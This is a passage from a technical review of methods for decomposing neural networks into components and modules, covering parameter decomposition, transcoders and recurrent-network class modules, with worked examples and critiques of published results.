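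### Transcoders and components tied to activations

The main alternative to splitting weights is the transcoder, a wide replacement layer that learns to imitate one of the model's feedforward layers while using only a few of its own units at a time. Because it is a new layer, it can produce similar outputs through a different computation. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward layers at once and found that, for a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. When transcoders were trained on the model's final predictions instead, as VPD is, the best ones did better than VPD, increasing the loss by about 0.23 compared with 0.42. But they depended heavily on the inputs used in training. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received one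 another's outputs, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. Transcoders also used almost all the extra units available, often by dividing one feature into several narrower ones, whereas VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 components whether its capacity was half or four times the usual size. The usual transcoders were more reproducible than VPD, with a similarity of up to 0.81 between runs.

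*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, ASPD, learns one set of on/off switches that must together describe the model's activations, so each switch comes to stand for a feature, a pattern that recurs in the activations and often has a recognisable meaning. Each switch also turns on one rank-one weight component, and the active components must reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. VPD infers a component's role from changes in the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away. ASPD is practical for larger models because its training signal comes from the matrix itself.

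Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They measured how interpretable the components were by asking another language model to pick the odd one out of five text samples, four that activate one component and one that belongs to a different component. Random guessing would score 0.2. They measured how precise an edit was by removing the components most relevant to a chosen feature and comparing the change in that feature with the change in all the others. A score of 1 is no better than removing random components.

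| Measure and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Odd one out, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Edit precision, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Edit precision, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit precision, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The table includes transcoders because they are the special case of the same scheme in which the direction that switches a component on is also the direction it reads. They do about as well as ASPD on several of these measures, so much of ASPD's advantage over VPD may come from training locally at the matrix rather than from the link to activation features. But adding that local signal to VPD helped only a little. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD's sparsity penalty often needs tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues used one setting for all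 three models, but report that adjusting it automatically did not change their conclusions.

ASPD achieves these scores partly by dropping two of the four requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and it isn't trained to make unneeded components removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements to the transcoder version and found that they generally made the results worse. The table therefore shows that ASPD's components are easier to interpret and edit, but not whether they are more faithful to the original computation in VPD's sense.

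They also split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for a mechanism that earlier researchers had mapped. The model uses this mechanism to complete sentences in which two people go to a shop and one hands something to the other, where it has to name the recipient. ASPD found components for the known steps, such as detecting a repeated name, and removing one query-key pair from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from that name. Some components were less specific than the steps they belonged to. For example, one in the sixth layer's attention responds to a token that follows any name, while the known step responds to a token that follows one particular name.

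## Assumptions that hold in feedforward networks and fail in recurrent ones

Most of the methods described so far were first developed to decompose feedforward networks. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) lists five obstacles to extending one of them, Pan and Rajan's class modules, to recurrent networks. Recurrent networks share weights across time, have a second set of weights for the hidden state, often contain gates, mostly use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, and come in several arrangements of inputs and outputs. The list is useful for other methods too, but it treats the recurrent loop mainly as weight sharing, and feedback is a separate and probably harder problem.

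### Each weight acts once per input

Masks and importance scores usually give each weight a single value. This suits a fully connected feedforward network, where each weight is used once per input, but a recurrent weight is used again at every time step, and each step's result feeds into the next step.

Consider a network with a single unit and no activation function:

$$h_t = w x_t + u h_{t-1}$$

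With w = u = 1, h₀ = 0 and the inputs 2, 3 and 1, the unit keeps a running total: 2, 5, 6. The table shows the effect of setting u to 0 at some steps only. (Step 1 doesn't matter, because there u only multiplies h₀, which is 0.)

| Steps without u | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Loss in h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

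The two separate losses add up to 7, but removing u at both steps costs only 5. If u₂ and u₃ stand for the weight at each step, the reason is easy to see:

$$h_3 = 1 + 3u_3 + 2u_2u_3$$

The first input, 2, must pass through u twice to reach h₃. Removing u at either step blocks it, so both single-step tests count it.

Gradient-based estimates have the same problem. With one shared weight, h₃ = 1 + 3u + 2u², so its slope is 3 + 4u, which is 7 at u = 1. A first-order estimate treats this slope as constant, so it gives a drop of 7 in h₃ when u is removed, while the actual drop is 5. The error grows with sequence length, and for ten inputs of 1 the estimated drop is 45 while the actual drop is 9. Averaging the slope as u rises from 0 to 1 gives the correct total of 5, but it assigns 1 to step 2 and 4 to step 3, and neither number is the drop from removing u at that step alone.

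Gradient scores can also fail in networks without recurrence. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey, one of APD's developers, recalls that a simple hand-built network with gates "gave us a lot of grief" because APD relied on gradients.

Better scores would still not determine which weights belong to a module. Suppose the function of interest is to add the last two inputs at step 3, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. This requires u at step 3 but not at step 2. Keeping u at every step gives 6 and removing it at every step gives 1, so whether u belongs to the module depends on the time step.

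### Data flows one way through ordered layers

Several methods depend on the order of a network's layers or units. Watanabe and colleagues grouped units by their connections to the previous and next layers. Pan and Rajan worked backwards from the output of a convolutional network, and could remove a position only after marking everything it fed for removal. In a densely connected recurrent layer, every unit feeds every unit at the next step, including itself, so no unit comes before any other and the backward rule would remove almost nothing. Unrolling the network over time restores an order, but the unrolled layers all share the same weights.

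Weight sharing is much less troublesome without feedback. A convolutional filter works at many image positions side by side, and none of its outputs go back into it. Switching it off at one position leaves its outputs at the others unchanged, so Pan and Rajan could simply list the positions that each module should zero. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position. Removing some of them at one position can affect later positions through attention, but the change only moves up through the layers, of which the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four, however long the text. (When a model generates text, its output returns as input, and that does create a loop.)

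Removing a weight at one step of a recurrent network changes the hidden state, which feeds into the next step, so the inputs to all later steps change too. In the one-unit network, an error of size e becomes uᵏe after k more steps. With u = 0.5, less than 0.1% of the error remains after ten steps. With u = 1 it stays the same size, and with u = 1.1 it is over a hundred times larger after fifty steps. The damage at the end of a sequence therefore depends both on what the removed weight was doing and on how much later steps shrink or amplify the error.

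Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to judge whether the average of a noisy signal was positive or negative. They split the recurrent matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, or modes, ordered from strongest to weakest. In one example, a network rebuilt from the 60 strongest modes handled two of the input conditions correctly. Adding the 61st mode made it give the same answer to both. The extra mode changed the dynamics only slightly in the region where the activity begins each trial, but this sent the activity towards the wrong endpoint, and nothing later in the trial brought it back.

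The opposite happened in networks that simulate an animal looking for a reward on a track. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents that received their own speed as an input and had to work out their position from it on trials without a cue to mark the reward. Activity in the two strongest modes followed the agent's location. A sudden change of speed at one step caused an error in this location estimate, and the network corrected it at the next step. When Hawes and Nolan cut the network down to its two strongest modes just before the correction, the error remained.

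The weaker modes supplied the correction through many small connections. Cutting their input to either leading mode reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero, while cutting the input to the weaker modes left it above 99%. An analysis that discards weak contributions could easily miss this function. A test at ordinary speeds could also miss it, because five modes were enough for more than 75% of the reward at those speeds. At half the usual speed, networks with 128 modes earned no reward on uncued trials.

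### A unit is either on or off

Pan and Rajan's procedure for fully connected networks treats a ReLU unit with an output of zero as inactive and removes its incoming weights. Tanh and sigmoid units have no clear off state. A tanh unit at −0.9, for example, sends as strong a signal as one at 0.9. Imtiaz and colleagues therefore compare how strongly a unit responds, on average, to examples of a class and to other examples. Using ReLU would not fully solve the problem, because a recurrent ReLU unit can be on at one step and off at the next.

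A gate can have an important effect when its output is low. A forget gate near 0 erases an LSTM's memory, and an update gate near 0 preserves a GRU's. Zeroing a gate's weights and bias doesn't switch it off, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. A forget gate stuck at 0.5 halves the existing memory at every step, so less than 0.1% of it is left after ten steps. Damage from this memory loss wouldn't show that the gate had been carrying information about the task.

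Zeroing everything that enters an LSTM unit, including the weights that produce its candidate memory, avoids this problem. The candidate is then tanh(0) = 0, so the memory stays at its starting value of 0 and the unit outputs 0. However, the test can no longer distinguish the roles of the gates.

### A unit has one set of incoming weights

Methods that sort or remove whole units implicitly treat each unit's incoming weights as a single set. Even a simple recurrent unit has two sets, a GRU unit has six (input and recurrent weights for each of its two gates and its candidate state), and an LSTM unit has eight. Two functions can therefore use the same unit through different weights.

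Tomoda and colleagues' graph of a GRU leaves out the gates' recurrent weights, so clustering it could miss a module that works mainly by controlling a gate. Imtiaz and colleagues considered two rules for choosing what to remove, either judging each gate by its own activity or removing a unit from all its gates at once based on its hidden state. Masks over individual weights, like those Csordás and colleagues trained on LSTMs, need neither rule because they can keep one of a unit's weights and drop another.

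### One input gives one output

Building a class module requires examples that belong to the class and examples that don't. This is simple when each image has one label. But a recurrent network that labels each word in "dogs bark" outputs "noun" at step 1 and "verb" at step 2, so the sentence is an example of both classes. Each example therefore has to specify a position as well as a sentence.

Labelling every word is one of five arrangements of inputs and outputs that Imtiaz and colleagues distinguish. The others are one input with one output, one input with a sequence of outputs, a sequence with one output, and an encoder-decoder, which reads a whole sequence before producing another, as in translation. Pan and Rajan designed their modules for image classifiers, which match only the one-input, one-output arrangement.

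Different outputs can also require the same weight to be both kept and removed at the same step. This happens if the one-unit network receives a fourth input, 5, and has to output the sum of the last two inputs at every step. The answer at step 3 should be 3 + 1 = 4, so h₃ has to include the second input, which requires keeping u at step 3. The answer at step 4 should be 1 + 5 = 6, so h₃ must contain only the third input, which requires removing u at step 3. Even a separate mask for every step cannot give both answers in one run, so the module also depends on which output one wants to explain.

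### Three ways to treat a shared weight

Researchers can handle weight sharing over time in three ways. They can use one mask for all steps (rolled decomposition), use a separate mask for each step (unrolled decomposition), or store a set of parameter components once and give each component a switch at every step. The table compares the storage each option needs for the recurrent matrix of a simple network with n units, T steps and C rank-one components, with n = 100, T = 20 and C = 200 as an example.

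| Treatment | Stored values | Example | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask for all steps | n² per module | 10,000 | Runs at any length |
| One mask per step | Tn² per module | 200,000 | Has no mask for step 21 |
| Components with switches | 2nC once, plus CT per sequence | 40,000 + 4,000 | Runs if something computes the new switches |

Using one mask for all steps takes little compute and leaves an ordinary recurrent network that can run for any number of steps. But the mask can't keep a weight u at step 3 and remove it at step 2, so a weight that the function needs at only one step has to stay in the module at every step. The network may also be inaccurate over long runs, because small errors from the removed weights have more time to build up.

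A separate mask for each step can express the difference, but it ties the module to positions in the sequence. If an extra word at the start of a sentence shifts the rest by one step, each word gets the mask meant for the word after it. Reusing the last mask for any further steps would be a guess, and Imtiaz and colleagues report no test on longer sequences. Their algorithm stores a separate copy of the weights for each step. A method that removes whole units can use less storage by keeping one copy of the weights and a list of the units to silence at each step. In the example, this list takes 2,000 on/off values.

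Switches separate what a component does from when the network uses it. All modules can share the same components, and the switches can depend on the content of a sequence rather than the step number. However, something has to set the switches. Cao and colleagues write the importance of component c at position t as g_{t,c}(X), where X is the whole input sequence, and VPD's importance network likewise uses later positions as well as earlier ones. This is acceptable for analysing a sequence afterwards, but a recurrent network at step 5 has not yet received the input for step 6. A module that runs on its own would need switches that depend only on inputs received so far. The table also leaves out the importance network, which in VPD was much larger than the model under study.

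### When the split is exact

In one special case, a recurrent layer separates into independent parts without any approximation. Suppose the recurrent matrix is block diagonal, meaning that its nonzero weights all lie in square blocks along the diagonal. Each block then connects a group of units only to itself, and the layer is the same as several small recurrent networks running side by side:

$$h_t^{(k)} = f\big(W^{(k)}x_t + U^{(k)}h_{t-1}^{(k)} + b^{(k)}\big)$$

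All the groups receive the same input, but no group's hidden state enters another group's update. Deleting one group therefore doesn't change the others at any step. In Béna and Goodman's networks, Q reaches its maximum when the groups are completely separated in this way. In an LSTM or GRU, the recurrent weights of every gate would need the same block structure.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, build a network this way from the start, using small recurrent networks of equal size and a matrix that mixes their outputs. They report that it performs about as well as ordinary recurrent networks on three sequence tasks. Making the small networks smaller also speeds up the computation because they can run in parallel.

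An ordinary trained network isn't divided into blocks, but a change of coordinates can help divide it. The new coordinates are combinations of units, such as the sum and difference of two units. Cai and colleagues prove that, for an even number of units, nearly any recurrent matrix is arbitrarily close to one that becomes block diagonal in suitable coordinates, with two-by-two blocks. Without an activation function, the network would then split exactly into these blocks.

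The activation function usually spoils this, because it acts on individual units and not on the new coordinates. Take two units with no input and the recurrent matrix

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without an activation function, the network preserves the difference between the units and discards their sum. The state (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), so the difference stays at 2 and the sum becomes 0. With ReLU, the new state is (1, 0), and the sum is 1. In general, the new sum with ReLU is half the size of the old difference, so the two quantities are no longer independent. Cai and colleagues use the approximation to motivate the design of a new network with blocks, and don't present it as an exact decomposition of an existing one.

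In a stack of ParaRNN layers, the exact split into blocks holds only within a layer, because each block in the second layer receives the outputs of all the blocks in the first. A block need not carry out one recognisable function, and a function may use several blocks. Each block also reuses its weights at every step, so the block structure shows which units interact but not when a particular weight matters.

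### Parameter decomposition on recurrent networks

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of APD, SPD, VPD or ASPD on a recurrent network. The published tests used small feedforward networks and transformers. The lack of recurrent tests is a little surprising, since generality was part of the motivation. In the AXRP interview, Sharkey says the developers wanted a method they wouldn't have to modify for a different architecture, and gives state-space models, which are recurrent, as an example. Bushnaq and colleagues write that parameter decomposition can "readily be applied to any architecture".

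It is reasonable to try VPD on recurrent networks. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) suggests that methods based on activations may work less well on these networks, which have a less clearly defined stream for their parts to read from and write to. VPD's formulas also adapt easily, because they already give each component a separate mask at each token position, and time steps can replace token positions.

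VPD requires that supposedly unneeded components be removable in any combination. Feedback would make this requirement harder to meet, because a removal that looks harmless at step 1 of a recurrent network could become harmful when combined with removals at later steps. A search for harmful combinations could therefore use removals from the whole sequence. VPD already fails this test on a four-layer transformer when the search runs long enough.

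Some recurrent weights may also have no sparse decomposition. Sharkey describes a network that rotates its internal state on every input. Every part of the rotation is needed every time, so the method should leave it as one component. If all of a network's mechanisms are always active, APD may return the original network. Holding a memory could pose a similar problem, because the weights responsible are needed at every step. Rotations are also among the basic two-by-two blocks Cai and colleagues use to describe recurrent dynamics, and there they produce waves that fade over time.

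The closest existing work on trained recurrent networks is by Krause and colleagues. After finding that the strongest modes were a poor guide to function, they looked for directions whose removal most changes the network's next hidden state, measured at states the network visits. Measuring over a single step avoids mixing a direction's own effect with the later effects of feedback. In the signal task, 15 of these directions were enough to maintain the original performance, compared with 88 of the strongest modes in an example network.

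Krause and colleagues also found separate sets of weights for some functions. Their network received two signals and a context input that indicated which one to judge. Directions chosen for one context worked poorly in the other, but directions chosen for positive answers worked fairly well for negative ones, so the network seems to reuse weights across answers but not across contexts. They conclude that much of the remaining connectivity plays no part in the task. Hawes and Nolan's results are a reason for caution about that conclusion, because their networks needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99% of the reward even at ordinary speeds, and removing the weak modes did the most harm at unfamiliar speeds.

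The few highest-ranked directions were mostly needed late in a trial, and a network rebuilt from them alone often performed worse because it failed early in the trial. Switching directions on or off at each step could describe this pattern directly, but Krause and colleagues kept the same directions throughout each trial.

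## Class modules in recurrent networks: one set of weights or one per time step

Imtiaz and colleagues built every class module in two versions: rolled, with one reduced set of weights for all time steps, and unrolled, with a separate set for each step. An unrolled module can therefore keep part of the network at some time steps and drop it at others.

### How the procedure builds a module

Starting from a trained network and labelled examples, the steps for one class are:

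1. Take a sample of inputs that belong to the class, and a similar number spread over the other classes.
2. Run both samples through the network and record every unit's hidden state at every time step.
3. For each unit, discard outliers and average the absolute values of its hidden state, separately for the two samples.
4. Remove the units that are more active for the other classes, starting with the largest difference, until the removals reach 20%.
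5. Apply each removal to all of the unit's gates.
6. Merge the outputs for the other classes, as Pan and Rajan did.

Step 3 uses absolute values because tanh outputs can be negative. Imtiaz and colleagues chose the 20% limit by starting at 10% and going up five percentage points at a time until the modules became too sparse to work well, which happened beyond 20%. Judging each gate separately in step 5 reduced accuracy about as much as removing a unit from all its gates at once, so they report only the results for the second method.

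For networks with ReLU units, the published algorithm uses a different rule. It removes a unit that is never active on the class sample, then restores it if it is active on any example of another class. The finished module therefore lacks only units that were inactive on every recorded example, which is a very mild reduction.

The two versions use the recorded values differently. In the paper's example, the class sample has 100 inputs of 10 steps each, so every unit has 1,000 recorded values.

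| | Rolled | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Values averaged at a time | 1,000 | 100 |
| Decisions per unit | 1 | 10 |
| Where a removal applies | All steps | One step |
| Copies of the recurrent weights in a module | 1 | 10 |

The next table shows made-up averages for three units over two time steps, without applying the 20% limit. Each pair gives the unit's average activity for the class, then its average for the other classes.

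| Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps | Rolled module | Unrolled module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.35 | Keeps it | Keeps it at step 1 only |
| b | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.30, 0.50 | Drops it | Drops it |
| c | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.65 | Drops it | Keeps it at step 2 only |

The rolled module loses unit c even at step 2, where the unit responds more strongly to the class than to the others.

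A network that gives an output at every step needs a different sample for each step. To build a verb module for a network that labels parts of speech, the procedure takes 100 sentences with a verb at step 1 and uses only their values at step 1. It then takes 100 sentences with a verb at step 2 and uses only their values at step 2, and so on. The rolled version pools all 1,000 values. All of them come from verbs, so pooling discards only the step at which each verb occurred.

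### Results for 60 networks

Imtiaz and colleagues trained 60 networks: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with one to four recurrent layers, for five arrangements of inputs and outputs.

| Arrangement | Dataset | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| One input, one output | MathQA, mathematics questions | 6 kinds of question |
| Sequence, one output | Clinc OOS, users' requests | 10 intentions |
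| One input, several outputs | Wiki-toxicity, comments from Wikipedia | 7 toxicity labels |
| Sequence, one output per word | Brown Corpus, English text | 12 parts of speech |
| Encoder-decoder | Tatoeba, translated sentences | English to French, German and Italian |

Except in translation, the modules vote on the answer, as Pan and Rajan's do. The table below shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the recombined modules and the original network. Each figure is an average over the four depths, calculated from the individual results in the paper.

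| Task and version | LSTM | GRU | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA, rolled | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Clinc, rolled | −0.6 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| Clinc, unrolled | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Toxicity, rolled | −51.3 | −2.3 | −15.2 |
| Toxicity, unrolled | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Parts of speech, rolled | −79.7 | −76.7 | −80.0 |
| Parts of speech, unrolled | −1.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

On average, rolled modules lost 0.7 points in networks with one output and 50.87 in networks with many outputs. Unrolled modules lost 0.2 and 1.02, respectively. Translation worked with both kinds of module. The BLEU score, which measures translation quality by comparing a translation with human reference translations, rose by 0.10 points with rolled modules and fell by 0.2 with unrolled ones.

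The two averages for one-output networks cover different sets of networks, because only the rolled average includes MathQA, whose networks run for a single step and can't be unrolled. On Clinc alone, rolled modules lost 1.24 points and unrolled ones 0.19, so separate weights for each step help somewhat even with only one output, mostly in the plain networks.

The paper's headline figure, an average accuracy loss of 0.6%, also needs some unpacking. It combines rolled modules for the 12 MathQA networks with unrolled modules for the 36 networks that have several steps, and leaves translation out. The headline BLEU gain of 0.10, on the other hand, comes from rolled modules. No single version of the method achieves both:

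| Version | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled throughout | −25.8 | +0.10 |
| Unrolled wherever possible, without MathQA | −0.74 | −0.2 |
| Headline | −0.6 | +0.10 |

The headline result is a fair summary for someone who picks the better version for each task, but it does not show how much is lost by splitting a recurrent network with one set of weights.

### Why the rolled modules fail

Imtiaz and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost timing. They argue that a network with an output at every step needs the units relevant to that step's output, while a network with one output relies only on its final hidden state.

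Rolled modules also work for translation, even though it produces a word at every step. This fits the explanation quite well, because a translation module handles a whole language, so its job stays the same throughout the sentence, and the procedure doesn't merge its outputs step by step. The important difference seems to be whether a module has to make a separate yes-or-no decision at each step.

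The part-of-speech results are harder to reconcile with it. The original network uses the same weights to recognise a verb at step 2 and at step 7, so pooling the two steps should give a reasonable picture of which units respond to verbs. Yet rolled modules that kept about 83% of the network lost at least 75 points in all 12 cases, so none labelled more than a quarter of the words correctly. Merging the outputs of uncut copies should have given the original answers, so the removals must have caused the loss. These networks may not tolerate losing a fifth of their units at every step, whichever units they are. Removing random units would test this, but Imtiaz and colleagues report no such comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether the rolled procedure removes the wrong units or just removes them at too many steps.

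There is another reason to suspect the second explanation, at least in gated networks. If removing a unit means zeroing everything that enters it, an LSTM unit removed from a rolled module outputs 0 at every step. If an unrolled module removes the unit only at step 5, when its memory is 0.8, all three gates are at 0.5 for that step and the candidate memory is 0. The memory drops to 0.4, and the unit still outputs 0.5 × tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.19. A GRU unit would likewise keep half of its hidden state, while a plain unit would output 0. Unrolled removal is therefore milder than rolled removal in LSTMs and GRUs, even if the units are chosen no better.

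The losses are consistent with this, since unrolled modules lost 1.41 points on average in plain networks, 0.34 in LSTMs and 0.48 in GRUs. But plain networks also lost more on MathQA, where there is only one step, so they may simply be more fragile.

The toxicity results are the clearest sign that timing isn't the only factor. All 12 networks had the same task and rolled procedure, but the GRUs lost far less than the others. Luck in training is an unlikely explanation, because every GRU lost less than every LSTM and every plain network. The two deepest LSTMs, which lost 94.6 and 80.8 points, account for most of the LSTM average. The two shallower LSTMs and all four plain networks lost between 14.7 and 15.3 points each. These similar losses suggest that the six networks' modules all failed in the same way, perhaps by giving the same fixed answer for every input.

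Imtiaz and colleagues don't discuss why the GRUs held up. One possible reason is that the procedure records hidden states, which show a GRU's whole memory but only the part of an LSTM's that the output gate lets through. An LSTM unit with a memory of 2 and an output gate at 0.05 has a hidden state of about 0.05. The unit looks inactive, so the procedure could easily remove it, even though it may be holding something that the network uses later.

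This might explain why LSTMs did worse than GRUs, but plain networks have no hidden memory of this kind and still lost 15 points. If the explanation were right, GRUs should also have had an advantage on parts of speech, but they lost nearly as much there as the other networks. The difference between GRUs and LSTMs on the toxicity data remains unexplained.

Average activity may be a poor guide to class modules in some recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues found that gated networks trained to repeat a sequence represent the token at each position with a particular order of magnitude. If a network stores information this way, an average over time steps mostly reflects the steps with the largest values, whatever the class.

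### Reusing and replacing modules

To test reuse, Imtiaz and colleagues joined two modules into a two-class classifier and compared it with a network trained from scratch on those two classes. Across all pairs, accuracy was 2.38 points lower on average. Pairs from the same network lost only 0.58 points. Pairs from different arrangements, and therefore different datasets, lost 6.22 points when one module came from MathQA and the other from the toxicity networks, and 3.25 when they came from Clinc and the Brown Corpus.

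Telling mathematics questions from toxic comments ought to be easy, so a loss of 6 points is large. The vote is a likely cause, because the two modules' confidence levels may not be comparable. In the thesis abstract reproduced in *Sayem Imtiaz defends Ph.D. thesis* (2024), Imtiaz writes that voting often performs poorly across datasets. He proposes three other ways of combining modules and tests them on 92 modules from convolutional networks, but not on modules from recurrent networks.

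For translation, reusing modules raised the BLEU score by 4.40 points on average. Imtiaz and colleagues compared two of the three language modules with a network trained on just those two languages. But the modules came from a network that had also learned the third language, and the researchers note that training on several languages tends to improve translation. The gain may therefore come mostly from that broader training rather than from splitting the network. The gain was also uneven, since the average change for GRUs was +3.83 but the median was −1.31.

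Replacing modules reduced performance more. The basic test took the least accurate network for a task and swapped in a module from the most accurate one, which should improve it. The average change was +0.07 points on MathQA, −1.03 on Clinc, −1.07 on toxicity and −2.66 on parts of speech, while translation gained 0.98 BLEU points. The headline loss of 7.16 points also includes swaps between different arrangements, which lost 8.47 on average. Those swaps give the network a new task, so they aren't repairs. The basic test is the repair an engineer would want to make, and its results were better than the headline loss, though still slightly negative on three of the four classification tasks.

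In the first of two examples, the experimenters added Ukrainian to a network that translated English into French, German and Italian. In the second, they replaced a poor Estonian-to-English module. The motivation was a translation of "ta on arst", whose pronoun has no gender, as "He is a doctor". They tried two sources for the new module, and the table gives average BLEU scores for the LSTMs.

| Task | Whole network trained from scratch | Module cut from another network | Small network trained for one language pair |
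|---|---|---|---|
| Add Ukrainian | 32.12 | 31.94 | 32.53 |
| Replace Estonian to English | 20.80 | 20.89 | 21.30 |

All the scores are close, and the approach clearly works, but the experiment is a weak test of decomposition. The best score in each row comes from a small translator trained separately and placed beside the existing modules. Each translation module takes in a whole sentence and produces a whole translation, so one could do the same by leaving the original network intact and sending Ukrainian requests to the new translator. The Estonian example was motivated by translations that refer to doctors as "he", but BLEU doesn't measure whether that problem remains.

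### How separate the modules are

Imtiaz and colleagues compared each module with its parent network using the Jaccard index, which averaged 0.82 for rolled modules and 0.83 for unrolled ones. They concluded that the modules differ significantly from their parents.

An index of 0.82 doesn't show whether the network had separable parts to begin with. Apart from its merged outputs, a module contains nothing that its parent lacks, so the index is just the share of the parent that the module keeps. If the procedure stops after removing 20% of the parent, this share can hardly fall below 0.80, so 0.82 shows only that the removals came close to the limit. The MathQA modules average 0.75, perhaps because merging the outputs changes further weights.

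The limit also forces any two modules to overlap heavily. If each drops a different 20% of the network, they still share 60% of it and together cover all of it, which gives an index of 0.6. If the removals are independent, the index is 0.64/0.96, or about 0.67. Lee and colleagues' boundary test requires an index of at most 0.5 and a reduction of at least 30%, so modules at the 20% limit would fail both conditions however accurate they were. Ngo and colleagues also count this work among the methods whose modules share a large part of their weights.

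High accuracy is less impressive when the modules are large, because ten near-copies of a network can reproduce its answers by voting. Lee and colleagues cite the work as one of several that rely mainly on test accuracy, and object that a test set covers too few of the possible inputs to show that behaviour is the same on the rest. They didn't try their own test on recurrent networks, so nobody knows how the unrolled modules behave on difficult inputs. Imtiaz and colleagues also report accuracy only for modules in combination, so the other eleven modules could be compensating for a verb module that is poor at recognising verbs.

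The procedure removes a few units that favour other classes and checks that the network can still recognise the target class. With four fifths of the network still there, this is much easier to pass than the reverse test, which would remove the units that matter most for verbs from the full network and check whether it can still label nouns. The reverse test was not run.

Besides being tied to a sequence length, unrolled modules need examples of every class at every time step. Nouns near the start of a sentence are common, but an uncommon part of speech may hardly occur at step 30, and the average for that step would then be computed from only a few values.

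Imtiaz and colleagues see it as an advantage that unrolled modules can capture which labels usually appear at which step. This is an advantage when test sentences follow the same pattern as the training sentences. Adding a neutral word to the start of every test sentence would be an easy way to measure how much accuracy depends on that pattern. The code and instructions for reproducing the results, described in ICSE's *Artifact for the paper* (2023), provide the materials for such checks.

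### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or a direct reply. The research group's overview, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), lists no later paper on splitting trained networks into class modules. Ngo and colleagues left recurrent networks and transformers for future work, and expected sequences and different activation functions to require substantial changes to their method.

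Some of the original researchers have since moved on to language models and a looser idea of a module. *IRepair*, by Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, repairs errors such as toxic output. According to *Sayem Imtiaz defends Ph.D. thesis*, the method treats each layer block of a transformer as a module, finds the most error-prone one and concentrates the repair there. Imtiaz reports that this made repairs 43.6% more effective and reduced disruption to the model's performance by 46%. The architecture already defines these modules, so the method doesn't have to decompose the network to find them.

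The nearest thing to a rolled module in a transformer comes from Bi, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NeMo*. They train image transformers to be modular from the start. A transformer for images cuts the picture into patches, which take the place of token positions. For every layer, a small additional network averages the layer's input over all the patches and produces one mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. That mask then applies at every patch:

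$$\tilde h_t = m \odot h_t, \qquad m = G\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t\Big)$$

Here xₜ and hₜ are the layer's input and output at patch *t*, N is the number of patches and G is the additional network. Across two transformers and four convolutional networks, the resulting modules were 58.10% smaller on average than those from Qi and colleagues' earlier method, and 1.72% more accurate.

One mask for all positions evidently works well in this setting, but the setting is easier than most of the recurrent ones because there is no feedback and each image has a single label. Rolled modules also did well in recurrent networks that give each input a single label. A transformer that labels every word would be more like the part-of-speech networks, but Bi and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

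## Modules as patterns of activity over time

Rolled and unrolled decomposition both divide a network's weights into parts, but neuroscientists who study recurrent networks usually look for modules in the network's activity instead. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) call such a module a dynamical motif, a recurring pattern of activity that carries out one computation, such as holding a direction in memory. The same weights can produce different motifs at different times, and several tasks can use the same motif.

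### Grouping units by task

Driscoll and colleagues built on an earlier experiment in which one recurrent network of 256 units learned 20 tasks, simplified versions of tests that neuroscientists give to monkeys. In a typical trial, the network receives a direction on a circle and later has to output the same direction ("pro" tasks) or the opposite one ("anti" tasks). In other tasks, it has to judge which of two stimuli is stronger, or whether two stimuli match. A rule input specifies which task to perform. In most tasks, a fixation input stays at 1 while the network should wait and drops to 0 when it should respond.

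The experimenters scored every unit on every task by its task variance, which measures how much the unit's activity depends on the stimulus. They turned off the noise inside the network, ran it on many stimuli and computed

$$TV_i(A)=\Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t)-\bar r_i(t)\big)^2\Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

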